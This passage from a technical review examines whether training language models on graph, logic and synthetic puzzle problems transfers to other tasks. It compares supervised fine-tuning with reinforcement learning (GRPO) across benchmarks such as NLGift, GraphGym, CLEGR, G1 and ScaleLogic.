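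Another possible cause is compression. To save memory, Zhang and colleagues stored Llama-2's weights at 4-bit precision and trained only small added matrices. *Generalizable LLM Learning of Graph Synthetic Data with Post-training Alignment* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from the same group, is mainly about reinforcement learning, but it also reports ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights in two newer models. They trained on connectivity and shortest paths.

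| Test | Qwen2.5-7B, before → after | Llama-3.1-8B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 70.2% → 61.5% | 72.2% → 62.4% |
| Knowledge Crosswords | 50.4% → 26.8% | 50.8% → 29.6% |
| ExplaGraphs | 82.9% → 66.8% | 83.2% → 74.0% |
| Proscript | 59.2% → 48.8% | 55.4% → 46.0% |
| Blocksworld, making plans | 11.4% → 22.6% | 7.4% → 20.2% |
| Blocksworld, checking plans | 45.0% → 70.6% | 56.2% → 66.0% |

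Both models got worse on all four of NLGift's everyday tests, so neither compression nor the age of Llama-2 can be the main cause. Both improved on Blocksworld, a set of block-stacking puzzles. These puzzles state their rules and ask for a sequence of moves, so they are more like graph search than the everyday questions are. Graph training can therefore help outside graph problems, at least with planning.

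Accuracy on Knowledge Crosswords fell from about 50% to just above the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests that fine-tuning damaged an ability the models already had. If their graph skills had merely failed to transfer, accuracy would have stayed about the same.

Rigid formats could cause such damage. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) attributes much of the poor generalisation after supervised fine-tuning to training on fixed instruction templates. Varying the instructions during training enabled models to handle new ones, and adding written reasoning helped them solve harder versions of the same tasks. The experiments did not test entirely different tasks. NLGift's prompts for new problems included instructions about the answer format, so format alone probably doesn't explain the losses on those problems.

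Transfer also depends on the strength of the base model. In NLGift, GPT-3.5 transferred better than Llama-2. Ren and colleagues trained models of different strengths on identical data and found that stronger ones improved across subjects, while weaker ones mostly learned to write longer answers. Their strongest evidence for transferable habits comes from Countdown, an arithmetic game. Training on long Countdown solutions, which include checking and backtracking, raised a 14-billion-parameter model's score from 77.8% to 91.5% on a mathematics test and from 37.5% to 43.8% on programming problems. Training on short solutions to real mathematics problems, with the long reasoning removed, helped less on both.

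This makes the style of NLGift's solutions a likely cause. They follow a fixed procedure for each graph problem, so a model can learn the procedure without learning to check its work or try another approach. Training the same model on the same graph problems, with either rule-written solutions or long exploratory ones, would test this directly. The GPT-3.5 solutions that Zhang and colleagues tried are not a good substitute for the exploratory ones, since GPT-3.5 was not a reasoning model.

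### GraphGym and newer models

*Unified Multi-Dimensional Benchmark for Complex Graph Reasoning in Large Language Models* introduced GraphGym in 2026. It has 202 tasks, most of which combine two to four simpler ones, on graphs of 10 to 10,000 nodes. Models either reason in text or write a program, and for programs the graph is given in the prompt or in a separate file. The table shows the five models that did best when the graph was in a file, plus a small model for comparison.

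| Model | Text, all sizes | Text, 10 nodes | Text, 1,000 nodes | Code, graph in prompt | Code, graph in file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Super | 29.2% | 70.1% | 10.0% | 46.5% | 75.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 35.1% | 77.6% | 18.2% | 48.0% | 75.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 44.5% | 83.0% | 29.6% | 46.7% | 74.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 47.4% | 84.8% | 29.9% | 36.0% | 74.3% |
| o4-mini | 48.9% | 83.5% | 34.4% | 57.3% | 74.1% |
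| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.2% | 13.0% | 2.5% | 22.9% | 35.9% |

The top five models score within 1.4 points of each other with a file, but almost 20 points apart in text, where their order is reversed. They are about equally good at working out what to compute, but differ in how well they carry out the computation themselves. The text scores may understate the reasoning models' ability, because most tests limited answers to 8,192 tokens and counted unfinished ones as wrong. None of these models is among the strongest of late 2026.

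Models can solve nearly all small textbook graph problems even when they work in text rather than code. On graphs of 10 nodes, Gemma-4-31B and DeepSeek-R1 both got 98.6% of single classical problems right, but only 82.5% and 72.5%, respectively, of problems adapted from programming exercises. *GTA* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests 24 classical problems on graphs of up to 60 nodes, and the older o3-mini scored 98.7% on its easy set and 75.1% on its hard one. Classical problems are easier still when models write code. *Rethinking and Benchmarking Large Language Models for Graph Reasoning* (2025) reports near-perfect scores on older benchmarks when a model designs an algorithm and then programs it.

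GraphGym also gives evidence on whether models can recognise a graph problem, which Shirai and colleagues did not test. Each task is described once in graph terms and once as a practical situation, such as planning courses or transport. The practical version lowered average accuracy by only 1.6 points in text and 2.9 in code. Recognising the problem is evidently not the main difficulty when the prompt or file still lists the links, as it does here but not in Proscript or StrategyQA.

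Two models with special graph training did poorly on GraphGym. GraphWiz, a version of Llama-2-7B trained on 17,158 examples covering nine graph problems, scored 4.2% in text, compared with 0.5% for the original model. Some of that lead came from putting answers in a readable form. GraphWiz's accuracy was 7.2% on single classical problems and 0.6% on problems from programming exercises, which is consistent with it having learned specific problems. It scored zero on graphs of 1,000 nodes, but even a sparse graph of that size takes about 9,000 tokens to write out and Llama-2 can read only 4,096, so that score is not evidence about its reasoning.

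GCoder, which writes programs, scored 16.1%, well below the 29.4% of Llama-3.1-8B without graph training. It often called functions that did not exist in its graph library. When the graph was in the prompt, it copied the graph correctly into its program only 9.6% of the time, compared with 55.1% for Llama-3.1-8B. As with Knowledge Crosswords, narrow training seems to have damaged skills the model already had. The result may not apply fully to the original GCoder, because it had not been released and the GraphGym researchers had to train their own copy.

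## When the graph is supplied in a different form

GCoder's copying errors show that a graph in the prompt is useful only if the model can work with its form. Besides plain lists of edges, some researchers have tried learned graph vectors, as in the IBM study, and structured summaries that the language model writes for itself before answering. Both help on some tasks but may not help on others.

### Graph-language models and CLEGR

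A graph-language model has three parts.

1. A graph encoder, usually a graph neural network, turns each node into a vector that also reflects its neighbours. For questions about the whole graph, the model pools these vectors.
2. A projector converts the result into vectors that the language model can read as if they were words.
3. The language model reads these vectors, then any text about the graph, then the question.

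If *E* is the encoder, *P* the projector and *L* the language model, the answer for a graph *G* is

*L*(*P*(*E*(*G*)), text, question).

Putting a soft prompt, which is the same for every graph, in place of *P*(*E*(*G*)) shows what the encoder adds.

*A Graph Talks, But Who's Listening* makes this comparison with a benchmark called CLEGR, which has 1,000 invented subway maps of about 27 stations each. A program lays out the lines, merges nearby stations into interchanges, and gives stations and lines random properties such as music, cleanliness and colour. It then fills question templates with names from the map and computes the answers.

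Half the maps come with fact questions, such as what music plays at a station. The other half come with reasoning questions, which need both the links between stations and the stations' properties. Suppose Ash is linked to Birch and Cedar, which are both linked to Dale, and Birch is dirty. The shortest route from Ash to Dale that avoids dirty stations then runs through Cedar.

Every model in the comparison also received the whole map as text, including the models with a graph encoder.

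### From subway maps to computer networks

To test transfer, the researchers built a second set of graphs representing computer networks. Nodes have a status and a firmware version instead of music and architecture, and the graphs are about the same size. Several questions have close counterparts in the subway set, such as whether a node is in a cycle. The table gives accuracy on the network reasoning questions. GraphToken is the method from Perozzi and colleagues that the IBM study also used, and TEA-GLM first aligns the encoder's output with the language model's word vectors.

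| Language model | Vectors before the text | Trained on subway maps | Trained on computer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8B | GraphToken | 33.2% | 52.3% |
| Llama 3, 8B | TEA-GLM | 32.9% | 47.9% |
| Llama 3, 8B | Soft prompt | 30.9% | 48.2% |
| Phi-3, 3.5B | GraphToken | 27.3% | 47.5% |
| Phi-3, 3.5B | TEA-GLM | 27.7% | 39.7% |
| Phi-3, 3.5B | Soft prompt | 26.8% | 46.4% |
| Phi-4, 14B | GraphToken | 39.3% | – |
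| Phi-4, 14B | TEA-GLM | 40.7% | – |
| Phi-4, 14B | Soft prompt | 36.8% | – |

Transfer accuracy was 12 to 20 points below direct training. The models with a graph encoder beat the soft prompts in all six transfer comparisons, but by at most 3.9 points, which the researchers don't count as a significant improvement. Their other results support that caution. The GraphToken scores mentioned earlier, 26.1% on Llama 3 and 36.1% on Phi-4, come from the same training and test sets, and both are below the soft prompts. The two GraphToken results for Llama 3 differ by 7 points, more than any of the leads over the soft prompts.

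The study has no untrained baseline, so nobody can calculate Performance Gap Recovered. For GraphToken on Llama 3, the value would be 0.41 if the untrained model scored 20%, and 0.14 if it scored 30%.

In a more informative control, the researchers trained models only on subway fact questions, then tested them on the network reasoning questions. GraphToken scored 34.3% with Llama 3 and 40.3% with Phi-4, slightly higher than after training on subway reasoning. The same was true in all five pairings they tested. Training on reasoning about subway maps therefore gave no measurable advantage over training on looking up facts. The ability to look up facts did transfer, with models trained on subway facts answering 83% to 99% of the network fact questions correctly.

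### Whether the models use the graph vectors

*A Graph Talks, But Who's Listening* concludes that these models rely mainly on the language model's handling of text and make little use of the graph encoder. On maps about three times as large, models with and without an encoder lost accuracy at nearly the same rate.

It is hard to show that an encoder helps on CLEGR, though, because the text already contains every link. The vectors mattered more on Cora, a set of scientific papers linked by citations, where the text left the links out. The task is to name each paper's topic. GraphToken on Llama 3 scored 86.7%, while a soft-prompted model that saw only the title and abstract scored 28.7%. The second score is surprisingly low, since an abstract usually reveals the topic. But the benefit of the vectors did not transfer. After training on a different citation dataset, GraphToken scored 5.1% on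 Cora and the soft-prompted model 16.6%. Picking one of Cora's seven topics at random would score 14.3%. The prompt listed topics from both datasets, which may explain how GraphToken scored below chance.

A more direct test gives a trained model the vector from the wrong graph. In *On the Token Collapse Phenomenon in Textual Graph Soft Prompting*, Di Francesco, Jain and colleagues (2026) did this with He and colleagues' G-Retriever on the three datasets of the other GraphQA.

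| What the model received | ExplaGraphs | SceneGraphs | WebQSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph vector and graph text | 85.6% | 81.4% | 70.3% |
| Vector from another graph, correct text | 84.5% | 80.3% | 69.8% |
| One learned vector for all graphs, correct text | 85.6% | 81.4% | 71.3% |
| Graph vector, no graph text | 66.4% | 30.2% | 41.3% |

Using the wrong vector made almost no difference, and a vector computed without any graph did just as well. Removing the text lowered scores by 19 to 51 points. The vectors could hardly have carried much information, since they were nearly identical for all graphs, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.985 (1 means the vectors point the same way). The encoder's output varied much more, so the projector removed most of the variation.

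Di Francesco and colleagues then changed the training so that the vectors differed from graph to graph. On SceneGraphs, accuracy fell to 72.5%, but the model now used the vectors, since swapping in another graph's vector lowered accuracy by 5.3 points. On ExplaGraphs, a simple probe could recover information about the graph from the vectors, but swapping them still had no clear effect on the answers. A vector can therefore contain information about the graph that the language model does not use. *When Graph Tokens Sink* (2026) reports a related mismatch, in which the graph vectors that stand out most inside the language model are not the most important for its predictions.

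### A causal graph that the model writes itself

In *Externalized CPDAG Summaries Improve LLM Causal Deduction*, Sun, Nogueira and colleagues (2026) left out the encoder and had the language model write the graph. Each problem in their main task, Corr2Cause, lists the correlations and independencies among a few variables, followed by a causal claim. The correct answer is "yes" only if the claim holds in every causal graph that fits the list.

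Suppose A and B each correlate with C but are independent of each other. C cannot cause either, because A and B would then correlate through it. Both arrows must point to C, so the correct answer to "Does A cause C?" is "yes".

Now suppose that A and B do correlate, but become independent once C is known. Three graphs fit. A may cause C, which causes B; B may cause C, which causes A; or C may cause both. A causes C in only one of them, so the answer is "no".

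A CPDAG (completed partially directed acyclic graph) summarises all the graphs that fit. It has an arrow where the direction is the same in all of them and a plain line where it differs. In Sun and colleagues' method, the model first fills in a fixed form with the linked pairs, the arrows and the plain lines, then gets the form back and judges the claim.

This raised the F<sub>1</sub> score of Qwen3.5-27B from 77.5 to 86.5, averaged over three runs. F<sub>1</sub> combines the share of "yes" answers that are right with the share of true claims that the model finds. The baseline already had instructions for working out the graph, so the instructions alone don't explain the gain. The extra step doesn't explain it either, because in a single run, writing the analysis as free text before answering gave 67.6, compared with 73.0 for the baseline and 86.4 for the form.

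The model also relied on the graph's content. When Sun and colleagues hid the original list and substituted a valid graph that reversed the correct answer, the model's answer changed in 90% of 192 cases. Reading the graph was easier than producing it. On 128 problems, supplying correct graphs from a program raised accuracy from 93.0% to 96.9%, and the whole gain came from six problems where the model had failed to produce a usable graph.

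### The same method on StepGame and CLUTRR

StepGame consists of stories about relative positions. For example, if A is above B and B is to the left of C, then A is to the upper left of C. Sun and colleagues tested two versions of GPT-5.6, Terra and Luna, in four conditions on 360 StepGame problems with 4 to 10 hops and on 320 CLUTRR problems.

- Direct: the model reads the story and the question together.
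- Prose: it restates the story's facts as text without seeing the question, then answers from that text alone.
- Structured: it writes the facts as a graph with labelled edges, again without seeing the question, then answers from the graph alone.
- Reference graph: it answers from a correct graph that the researchers supply.

| Task and model | Direct | Prose | Structured | Reference graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
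| StepGame, Terra | 99.7% | 70.6% | 83.1% | 94.2% |
| StepGame, Luna | 99.4% | 19.4% | 71.4% | 98.1% |
| CLUTRR, Terra | 69.1% | 70.6% | 17.8% | 34.1% |
| CLUTRR, Luna | 68.4% | 55.0% | 22.2% | 34.1% |

On StepGame, the graph was a much better record of the story than prose. Both models read the reference graph almost perfectly, so most of the loss in the structured condition came from writing the graph. Neither form of notes was as good as the story itself, so the comparison shows which notes are better but gives no reason to take notes on StepGame. Sun and colleagues chose StepGame after they knew the CLUTRR result, although they fixed the main comparison before the first full run.

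The ranking reversed on CLUTRR. Terra lost no accuracy when it answered from its own prose notes, so the notes kept the facts it needed. Its accuracy fell by 53 points when the notes took the form of a graph. Errors in writing the graph explain only part of this drop, since Terra still scored 35 points below its direct score when given the reference graph. Both models scored 12 to 16 points higher with the reference graph than with their own graphs.

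When the models answered from the reference graph, most of their wrong answers were "no relation". Sun and colleagues infer that composing kinship relations from a graph is itself hard for the models. But the models also had to compose relations when they answered from the story or from prose, and they did so correctly far more often, so the kinship rules can't be the main obstacle. Something about the graph's notation, or the instructions for reading it, must have stopped the models from applying rules they could apply to the story and prose.

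The models may have answered "no relation" because they misread the direction of the edges. In the story about Allison and Elvira, an edge written (Pedro, Nancy, mother) could mean that Nancy is Pedro's mother or that Pedro is Nancy's. If a model reads all three edges the wrong way round, Elvira becomes the grandchild of Allison's sibling. CLUTRR has no label for that relation, so "no relation" would be a reasonable reply. Or the models may have treated the graph as a complete list of relations and answered "no relation" whenever two people had no edge between them. The study doesn't specify the edge format for CLUTRR, so both explanations are guesses.

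### What has to match

A representation can work on a new task only if it keeps the information the task needs. A graph with edges labelled "parent" would be enough to find that Elvira is Allison's grandparent, but not to choose between "grandmother" and "grandfather". Such losses are more likely when a model writes notes before seeing the question, because it can't select details to suit the question. Vectors can also leave out needed information. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Graph Evidence Is Not Enough* that a larger language model cannot recover what an earlier step has removed from the graph.

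The system that writes the graph and the system that reads it must also use the same conventions for direction and labels. Labelled facts can work for CLUTRR when the reading system is built for them, as the logic program from Zhang, Alomrani and colleagues was. Conventions that suit only one reading system don't transfer to others, such as the relation words that Mohsenvand's tuned language model used as private codes.

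Finally, the model needs to be able to read the form in which the graph is supplied. The PrOntoQA graphs that Shirai and colleagues converted by hand worked almost perfectly for the model they had trained on that format but were useless to the untrained one. Guo and colleagues tested reading skill by asking how many hops, from one to five, separated two nodes. G-Retriever scored 0% on all four of their datasets, largely because it never gave a single number as its answer. With more lenient marking it scored 20% to 46%, compared with 20% for guessing. A system that labelled the two nodes, put nearby nodes next to them and kept the vectors of linked nodes close together scored 37% to 77%.

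These requirements suggest how to find out what went wrong on CLUTRR. Researchers could give GPT-5.6 the same reference graphs in three versions: with bare labelled edges, with a note on how to read the edges' direction, and with each edge written as a sentence such as "Nancy is Pedro's mother." If the note alone brought accuracy back to about 70%, direction was the problem. If only the sentences did, the models have trouble with the edge notation more generally. If neither helped, researchers could next change the instructions for answering from the graph.

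## Reinforcement learning on graph and logic problems

Most of the language models described so far learned to reason about graphs by supervised fine-tuning, and those in the NLGift experiments often lost skills they already had. Since 2025, researchers have also trained models on such problems by reinforcement learning on checked answers, and several report much better transfer.

### One update, step by step

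In supervised fine-tuning, the model receives a question with a finished solution, and training makes every token of that solution more probable. It minimises

loss = −Σ<sub>t</sub> log *P*(token *t* | question, earlier tokens).

In reinforcement learning on checked answers, the model writes several solutions to each problem, a program scores them, and training makes the better ones more probable. Supervised fine-tuning instead trains the model to reproduce a given solution, so it doesn't reward reaching the right answer by a different route.

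The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). Take the five-node graph from the first section, with edges (0, 1), (0, 2), (1, 2), (2, 3) and (3, 4), and ask for a shortest path from node 0 to node 4. Suppose the model writes four answers. A program gives each a reward *r*, and GRPO turns the rewards into advantages:

*A*<sub>i</sub> = (*r*<sub>i</sub> − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

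| Answer | Check | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 2, 3, 4 | Correct | 1 | +1.73 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | One link too long | 0 | −0.58 |
| 0, 3, 4 | No link from 0 to 3 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 0, 2, 4 | No link from 2 to 4 | 0 | −0.58 |

The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.433, so the correct answer gets 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73. For each token, training then maximises

min(ρ*A*, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) *A*),

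where ρ is the token's new probability divided by its old one. If ε is 0.2, the model gains by making the tokens of the correct answer up to 20% more probable and those of the wrong answers up to 20% less probable, but gains nothing by going further in one update. Many versions also subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model.

If two of the four answers had been right, the advantages would have been +1 for the right answers and −1 for the wrong ones, so a rare success gets a larger advantage than a common one. If all four had been wrong, every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from the question.

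GRPO could transfer better for two reasons. The model trains on text it was already likely to write, so its other behaviour should change less, and it can keep any approach that works instead of copying a fixed procedure. But because the model learns from its own answers, GRPO can only reinforce those it sometimes produces, so it might make existing skills more reliable without adding new ones.

### G1: fifty graph tasks

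*G1* collects 50 graph tasks, from counting nodes to the travelling salesman problem, with 2,000 training questions for each. It takes graphs of 5 to 35 nodes from real networks and writes them as edge lists. Where the answer is a set, the program gives partial credit equal to the number of nodes in both the model's answer and the correct one, divided by the number in either. Naming 0 and 1 as the neighbours of node 2 above, and leaving out 3, would score 2/3.

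The researchers started with two sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct. These models almost never solved the hardest tasks, so GRPO would have had almost no correct solutions to reinforce. The researchers therefore first fine-tuned the models on about 4,500 correct solutions from a larger model, then trained them with GRPO for 300 steps.

| Test | 3B, before → after | 7B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| The 50 training tasks, new questions | 22.7% → 59.8% | 32.1% → 66.2% |
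| GraphWiz | 36.4% → 50.1% | 44.7% → 57.1% |
| GraphArena | 14.9% → 24.8% | 28.8% → 41.1% |
| Node classification and link prediction | 65.7% → 75.2% | 85.5% → 87.3% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 82.0% → 79.3% | 86.3% → 87.5% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 62.2% → 61.8% | 69.8% → 71.8% |
| MMLU-Pro (questions from many subjects) | 38.5% → 37.1% | 45.8% → 48.6% |

On the GraphWiz benchmark, G1's 7B model scored 57.11%, compared with 44.69% for its base model and 49.61% for a model fine-tuned on GraphWiz's own training data. The fine-tuned model had an older base, which weakens that comparison. The results on GraphArena, where nodes have people's names, are more informative. The fine-tuned model scored 0.85% there, while G1 gained 12 points.

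Most of this transfer is to new wording and new graphs, not to new tasks. G1's training set shares cycle detection, shortest path, topological sort and maximum flow with GraphWiz, and several tasks with GraphArena. On GraphWiz's hardest class of problems, the 7B model's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 72.6%.

One experiment does hold out the easy and medium tasks, training a 3B model by reinforcement learning on the harder ones only. The model scored 69.4% on the easy tasks and 70.6% on the medium ones, compared with 45.7% and 30.2% for the base model. But the warm-up alone had brought the ordinary 3B model to 65.6% and 67.6%. If the model trained on hard tasks had the same warm-up, reinforcement learning added only 3.8 points on the easy tasks and 3.0 on the medium ones.

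The warm-up also makes the results on node classification (naming a paper's topic) and link prediction (judging whether two papers are linked) harder to interpret. For the 3B model, it accounts for nearly the whole gain, with scores of 75.1% before reinforcement learning and 75.2% after. For the 7B model, it lowered the score from 85.5% to 73.2%, and reinforcement learning then restored it. *TRN-R1-Zero* (2026) provides clearer evidence because it trained its 7B model with reinforcement learning alone. That model trained only on node classification but gained 16.1 points on one link-prediction test.

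On benchmarks that don't involve graphs, the 7B model improved slightly and the 3B model got slightly worse. The gains on GSM8K and MATH are small enough to be chance, given the size of those tests. The 2.8-point gain on MMLU-Pro, a much larger test, is harder to attribute to chance. Overall, G1 provides clearer evidence that training on graph problems did little damage to performance on other tasks than that it improved it.

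A case study of shortest-path problems suggests how the models improved. The original 3B model often attempted Dijkstra's algorithm but made mistakes in the running table of distances it requires. After reinforcement learning, the models mostly switched to breadth-first search or to tracing paths by inspection. The original model could already use all of these approaches, so in this case training changed which one it chose and how carefully it carried it out.

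*GRAIN* (August 2026) reports less favourable results. On six graph tasks with altered names and storylines, the 3B version of G1 scored 5.9%, while a newer Qwen3 model without graph training scored 28.7%. The models have different base models, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of G1's training, but 5.9% is low for a model meant to handle new wording.

### Rewards for answers and rewards for steps

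In their follow-up to NLGift, Zhang and colleagues asked whether reinforcement learning could succeed on the everyday tests where fine-tuning had failed. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 1,000 connectivity and shortest-path problems, using one of two rewards. The answer reward depends only on the final answer, apart from a small bonus for format. The step reward also uses a program to rebuild the graph and check each written step. It subtracts 2 points for inventing an edge or a weight, which is twice the reward for a correct answer.

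On new graph problems, Llama scored 93.2% with rewards for steps and 81.7% with rewards for answers. The gap widened when fine-tuning came before reinforcement learning, with scores of 93.5% and 59.2%.

The everyday tests were the four from NLGift, the two from Blocksworld, and two on little-known facts from Wikipedia. Zhang and colleagues report an average relative gain of 12.9%, with averages for individual versions of the models ranging from −0.7% to +36.7%. The version with the second-highest average, +36.5%, got worse on five of the eight tests. Its average was high because its accuracy at making Blocksworld plans rose from 7.4% to 37.0%, a relative gain of 400%. In percentage points, its scores fell by an average of 4.7. Across all twelve versions, some of which used preference training instead of GRPO, scores fell by an average of 1.7 points.

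Sorting the results by training method is more informative. The table gives the average change over the eight tests, in percentage points.

| Training on graph problems | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | −1.5 | −4.9 |
| GRPO, answer reward | −0.6 | +1.4 |
| GRPO, step reward | +0.6 | +0.7 |
| Fine-tuning, then GRPO, answer reward | −1.6 | −1.7 |
| Fine-tuning, then GRPO, step reward | −4.3 | −4.7 |

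Reinforcement learning alone barely changed the average. Fine-tuning lowered it, and reinforcement learning afterwards did not reliably restore it, whereas in G1 it did. The advantage of checking steps did not carry over to everyday tests, where neither reward was consistently better.

Scores on individual tests changed more than the averages. With answer rewards, Llama's score rose from 29.7% to 59.3% on one of the Wikipedia tests and fell from 55.4% to 25.8% on Proscript, which tests ordering the steps of a plan. Graph problems contain no facts about the world, so the Wikipedia gain probably reflects a change in how the model answered rather than in what it knew.

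Zhang and colleagues also split StrategyQA questions into individual steps. The Qwen models had not learned to build full answers from these steps. When they got every step right separately, they still failed the full question at least 25% of the time. They also got at least one step wrong on at least half of the full questions they answered correctly.

### From invented families to real questions

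Kabra, Yin and colleagues (2026) report much more success in *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning*. They used GRPO to train four models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 10,000 problems from each of four datasets. In the first, which is close to CLUTRR, the model must work out how two people in a random family tree are related. In the second, it answers questions such as "Who is the nephew of a birdwatcher's friend?" from 25 short articles about invented people. The other two contain arithmetic problems and Knights and Knaves puzzles.

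The five test sets contain questions that require combining facts from several passages, mostly from Wikipedia. Training on invented worlds improved results on all five. Training on the birdwatcher-style questions raised the smallest model's F<sub>1</sub> by 56% to 131% in relative terms. Training directly on real questions worked better. Supervised fine-tuning on written solutions improved the models on the invented worlds, but not on the real questions.

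These results may differ from Zhang and colleagues' because the skill that transfers is following links through a text. In these tests, as in the training problems, the prompt states every fact the model needs, while StrategyQA and Proscript leave the facts out. But Kabra and colleagues also used labeled relations and ten times as many problems per model as Zhang and colleagues, so the match between training and test is not the only possible explanation.

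### ScaleLogic: deeper proofs and richer logic

Which features of the training problems matter? Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, built a generator called ScaleLogic that varies two of them separately. Each problem lists facts and rules, mostly in made-up words, and four candidate conclusions, of which exactly one follows. For instance:

- Ann is a blick. Anyone who is a blick is a dorn or a fep. Ann is not a fep. If Ann is a dorn, then Ann is a wug.

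It follows that Ann is a dorn, and then that she is a wug. Proof depth is the number of such steps in a row. Logical expressiveness is the range of connectives in the rules. The simplest setting has only "if–then", and four richer ones add "and", "not", "or" and "for all" in turn. The generator makes each wrong candidate by writing a complete proof and then removing or reversing one fact or rule in it, so a model has to work through the proofs to spot the wrong candidates.

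Wang and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with a variant of GRPO until it reached 90% on new problems of the same kind. The number of training steps *T* grew with depth *D* as

*T* ∝ *D*<sup>γ</sup>.

Doubling the depth about doubles the training needed when γ = 1.05 and multiplies it by six when γ = 2.60. The models were then tested on six sets of mathematics problems and two of mostly science questions, on which the original model averaged 49.4%.

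| Connectives | γ | Gain at depth 12 | Largest gain at any depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| If–then | 1.05 | +0.5 (depth 16) | +2.6 |
| with "and" | 1.67 | +2.0 | +2.6 |
| with "not" | 1.77 | +2.3 | +4.5 |
| with "or" | 2.11 | +4.9 | +6.8 |
| with "for all" | 2.60 | +8.1 | +10.7 |

Richer logic gave larger gains at the same depth. Extra training could explain part of this, since richer problems take longer to learn, but gains still rose with richer logic, from 2.3 to 6.3 points, when Wang and colleagues compared models after about 100 training steps each. Depth alone helped little, as if–then chains 96 steps deep, which resemble long CLUTRR chains because they apply one rule after another, added only 2.3 points. Problems with "or" require a model to consider alternatives and rule some out, which also helps in mathematics.

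Wang and colleagues ran the best controls of any study here. They repeated one of the richest settings, at depth 8, on the same problems but with other kinds of training.

| Training | New logic problems | Change on the eight tests |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for correct answers | 90.3% | +6.3 |
| Reward for answer format only | 37.4% | −0.03 |
| Random reward | 32.2% | −1.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on correct proofs | 97.3% | −25.3 |

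Neither learning the answer format nor reinforcement learning as such explains the gain. Fine-tuning produced the model that was best at logic but by far the worst at mathematics. However, it taught one particular style of solution, with an average of 6.6 stated facts compared with 50.5 after reinforcement learning, and used a learning rate ten times as high. Training on longer, more exploratory solutions might have done less harm, as Ren and colleagues found with arithmetic puzzles.

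Longer output is harder to rule out as a cause. During training, the average response to the logic problems grew from 1,700 tokens to 5,600. Qwen3 has a "thinking" mode, in which it reasons at length before answering, and Wang and colleagues trained it with that mode off. Training on logic problems may have taught the model to reason, or it may have brought back the long reasoning that Qwen3's developers had already trained into it. Scores for the original model with thinking mode on would help distinguish these explanations.

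Most settings had only one training run, but chance is unlikely to explain the main result. Six models trained separately on the richest logic, at depths from 4 to 14, scored higher on the eight tests with each increase in depth, from 51.2% to 60.1%. The 8-billion-parameter model's largest gain was nearly the same, at 9.6 points.

### Small effects from single puzzles

Results for individual puzzle types are much less certain. In *LogicPuzzleRL*, Wong, Deng and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a model on seven kinds of puzzle, then tested it on seven sets of mathematics problems. The original model averaged 44.5% on these sets.

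| Training puzzles | Change in points |
|---|---|
| Zebra puzzles (who lives in which house) | −0.6 |
| Sudoku | +0.4 |
| Cryptarithms | +0.5 |
| Magic squares | +0.7 |
| Graph connectivity | +0.8 |
| Knights and Knaves | +1.2 |
| Nonograms (grid pictures from number clues) | +2.3 |
| All seven together | +3.7 |

Wong and colleagues infer that some puzzles teach skills that mathematics needs and others do not, but the scores can't support this. Graph connectivity raised the average, but the average would have fallen without three more correct answers on AMC23, a 40-question test. The loss from zebra puzzles is mainly one fewer correct answer on the 30-question AIME 2024. Even the gain from all seven puzzles comes entirely from the three smallest tests, with 18 more correct answers out of about 160. On the four larger tests, the average fell by 0.7 points. Wong and colleagues report no repeated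 runs.

Training on a wider mix of problems may still help. In *RESYN* (He, Weir and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote 418 puzzle generators, each with a program to check answers. Training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 16,000 of the resulting problems raised its score from 65.9% to 75.2% on a set of reasoning tasks and from 82.3% to 91.4% on GSM8K. Using more generators improved results even when the total number of problems stayed the same, much as wider coverage of the map did for shortest paths. But *G1* reports 86.3% on GSM8K for the same model before further training, so almost half of the GSM8K gain could come from a low baseline.

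### The same mathematics problems, two methods

The phrase "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes" comes from a 2025 paper by Chu and colleagues on supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL) in a card game and navigation. Huan and colleagues extended the claim to general abilities. They trained the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on about 47,000 mathematics problems, either with the RL method GRPO or by fine-tuning on correct solutions that a larger model wrote with or without its long thinking mode. Each score below is an average over four tests.

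| Training | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7% | 30.2% | 45.7% |
| Fine-tuning, short solutions | 32.2% | 44.1% | 29.0% |
| Fine-tuning, long solutions | 49.8% | 45.3% | 21.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.8% | 51.0% | 53.2% |

The 51.0% is the average of the four scores in the paper, which misprints it as 60.0%. Without the planning test that distorted the transferability index, the difference on other reasoning is wider, with a gain of 0.9 points from long solutions and 9.5 points from reinforcement learning.

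Fine-tuning changed the model much more than reinforcement learning did. On instruction-following requests, the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between the model's old and new probabilities, was 0.283 after fine-tuning on short solutions and 0.019 after reinforcement learning. When asked to write a resignation email, the model fine-tuned on long solutions filled its response with words such as "Wait" and "Hmm", a pattern carried over from its mathematics training.

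That habit may explain much of the loss on other tasks. In one of them, HaluEval, the model judges whether a text contains invented information. Both fine-tuned models scored about 3%, far below the 50% expected from guessing yes or no, so they probably failed to give an answer the scoring program could read. This failure makes a model less useful, but it doesn't necessarily mean the model has forgotten anything.

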